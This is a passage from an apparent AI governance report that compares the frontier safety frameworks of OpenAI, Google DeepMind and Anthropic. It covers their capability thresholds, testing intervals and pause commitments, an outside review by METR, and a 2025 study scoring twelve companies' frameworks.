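| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before releasing a frontier model, and for some internal agents and unexpectedly large gains | No fixed figure; a test result counts as a lower bound on capability |
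| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | At regular intervals, with early-warning tests | An alert level below the dangerous one, which the company can adjust if progress speeds up |

Google DeepMind's alert level is the closest of the three to the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed. It works only if a model does not pass both the alert level and the critical capability level between two rounds of tests. The first version of the framework, published in 2024, aimed for a round of tests each time effective compute grew sixfold, but a single new model could exceed that increase.

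The companies also differ in what they do when they cannot rule out a capability. OpenAI can apply the safeguards for a higher rating as a precaution, as it did in July 2025 for an agent that might have helped novices make biological weapons. Its framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model rated "High", and also during development if the rating is "Critical". When a model triggers an alert at Google DeepMind, the company assesses more closely how near the model is to the dangerous level, then plans a response.

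Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing its assessment of the risks and explaining why the benefits justify them. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, though it says it may pause in other cases too. It argues that if one developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thinks on balance that admitting these limits is better than retaining commitments that a company would not follow in practice.

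Anthropic can count one of its thresholds as met on the basis of a forecast. The threshold covers AI that could replace all the company's researchers, or that plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress, whether Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing from 10 November 2026 stating that Anthropic had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

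METR's outside *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. A rule that takes a company's expectations into account can prompt precautions before a test detects the capability, which is useful if gains may come suddenly. It also gives outsiders less to check, because much of the evidence is the company's own view of its unfinished models.

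### An assessment of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%. The median was 18% and the lowest was 8%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using each other's practices.

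Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They focused on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and did not describe a process for detecting new threats. For emergent capabilities, this is the most serious gap in the assessment. As written, the Code goes further by requiring open-ended testing.

Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a safety margin is large enough. Promises about pausing development often included phrases such as "may consider".

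The scores are based on what companies wrote, and mostly on whether a commitment was present, so they are weak evidence of how well any company carried it out. The scoring criteria also came partly from SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues did the work. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, adding regular risk reports and a process for outside review but making its promise to pause more conditional. A company can also do more than its framework requires, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Mythos Preview.
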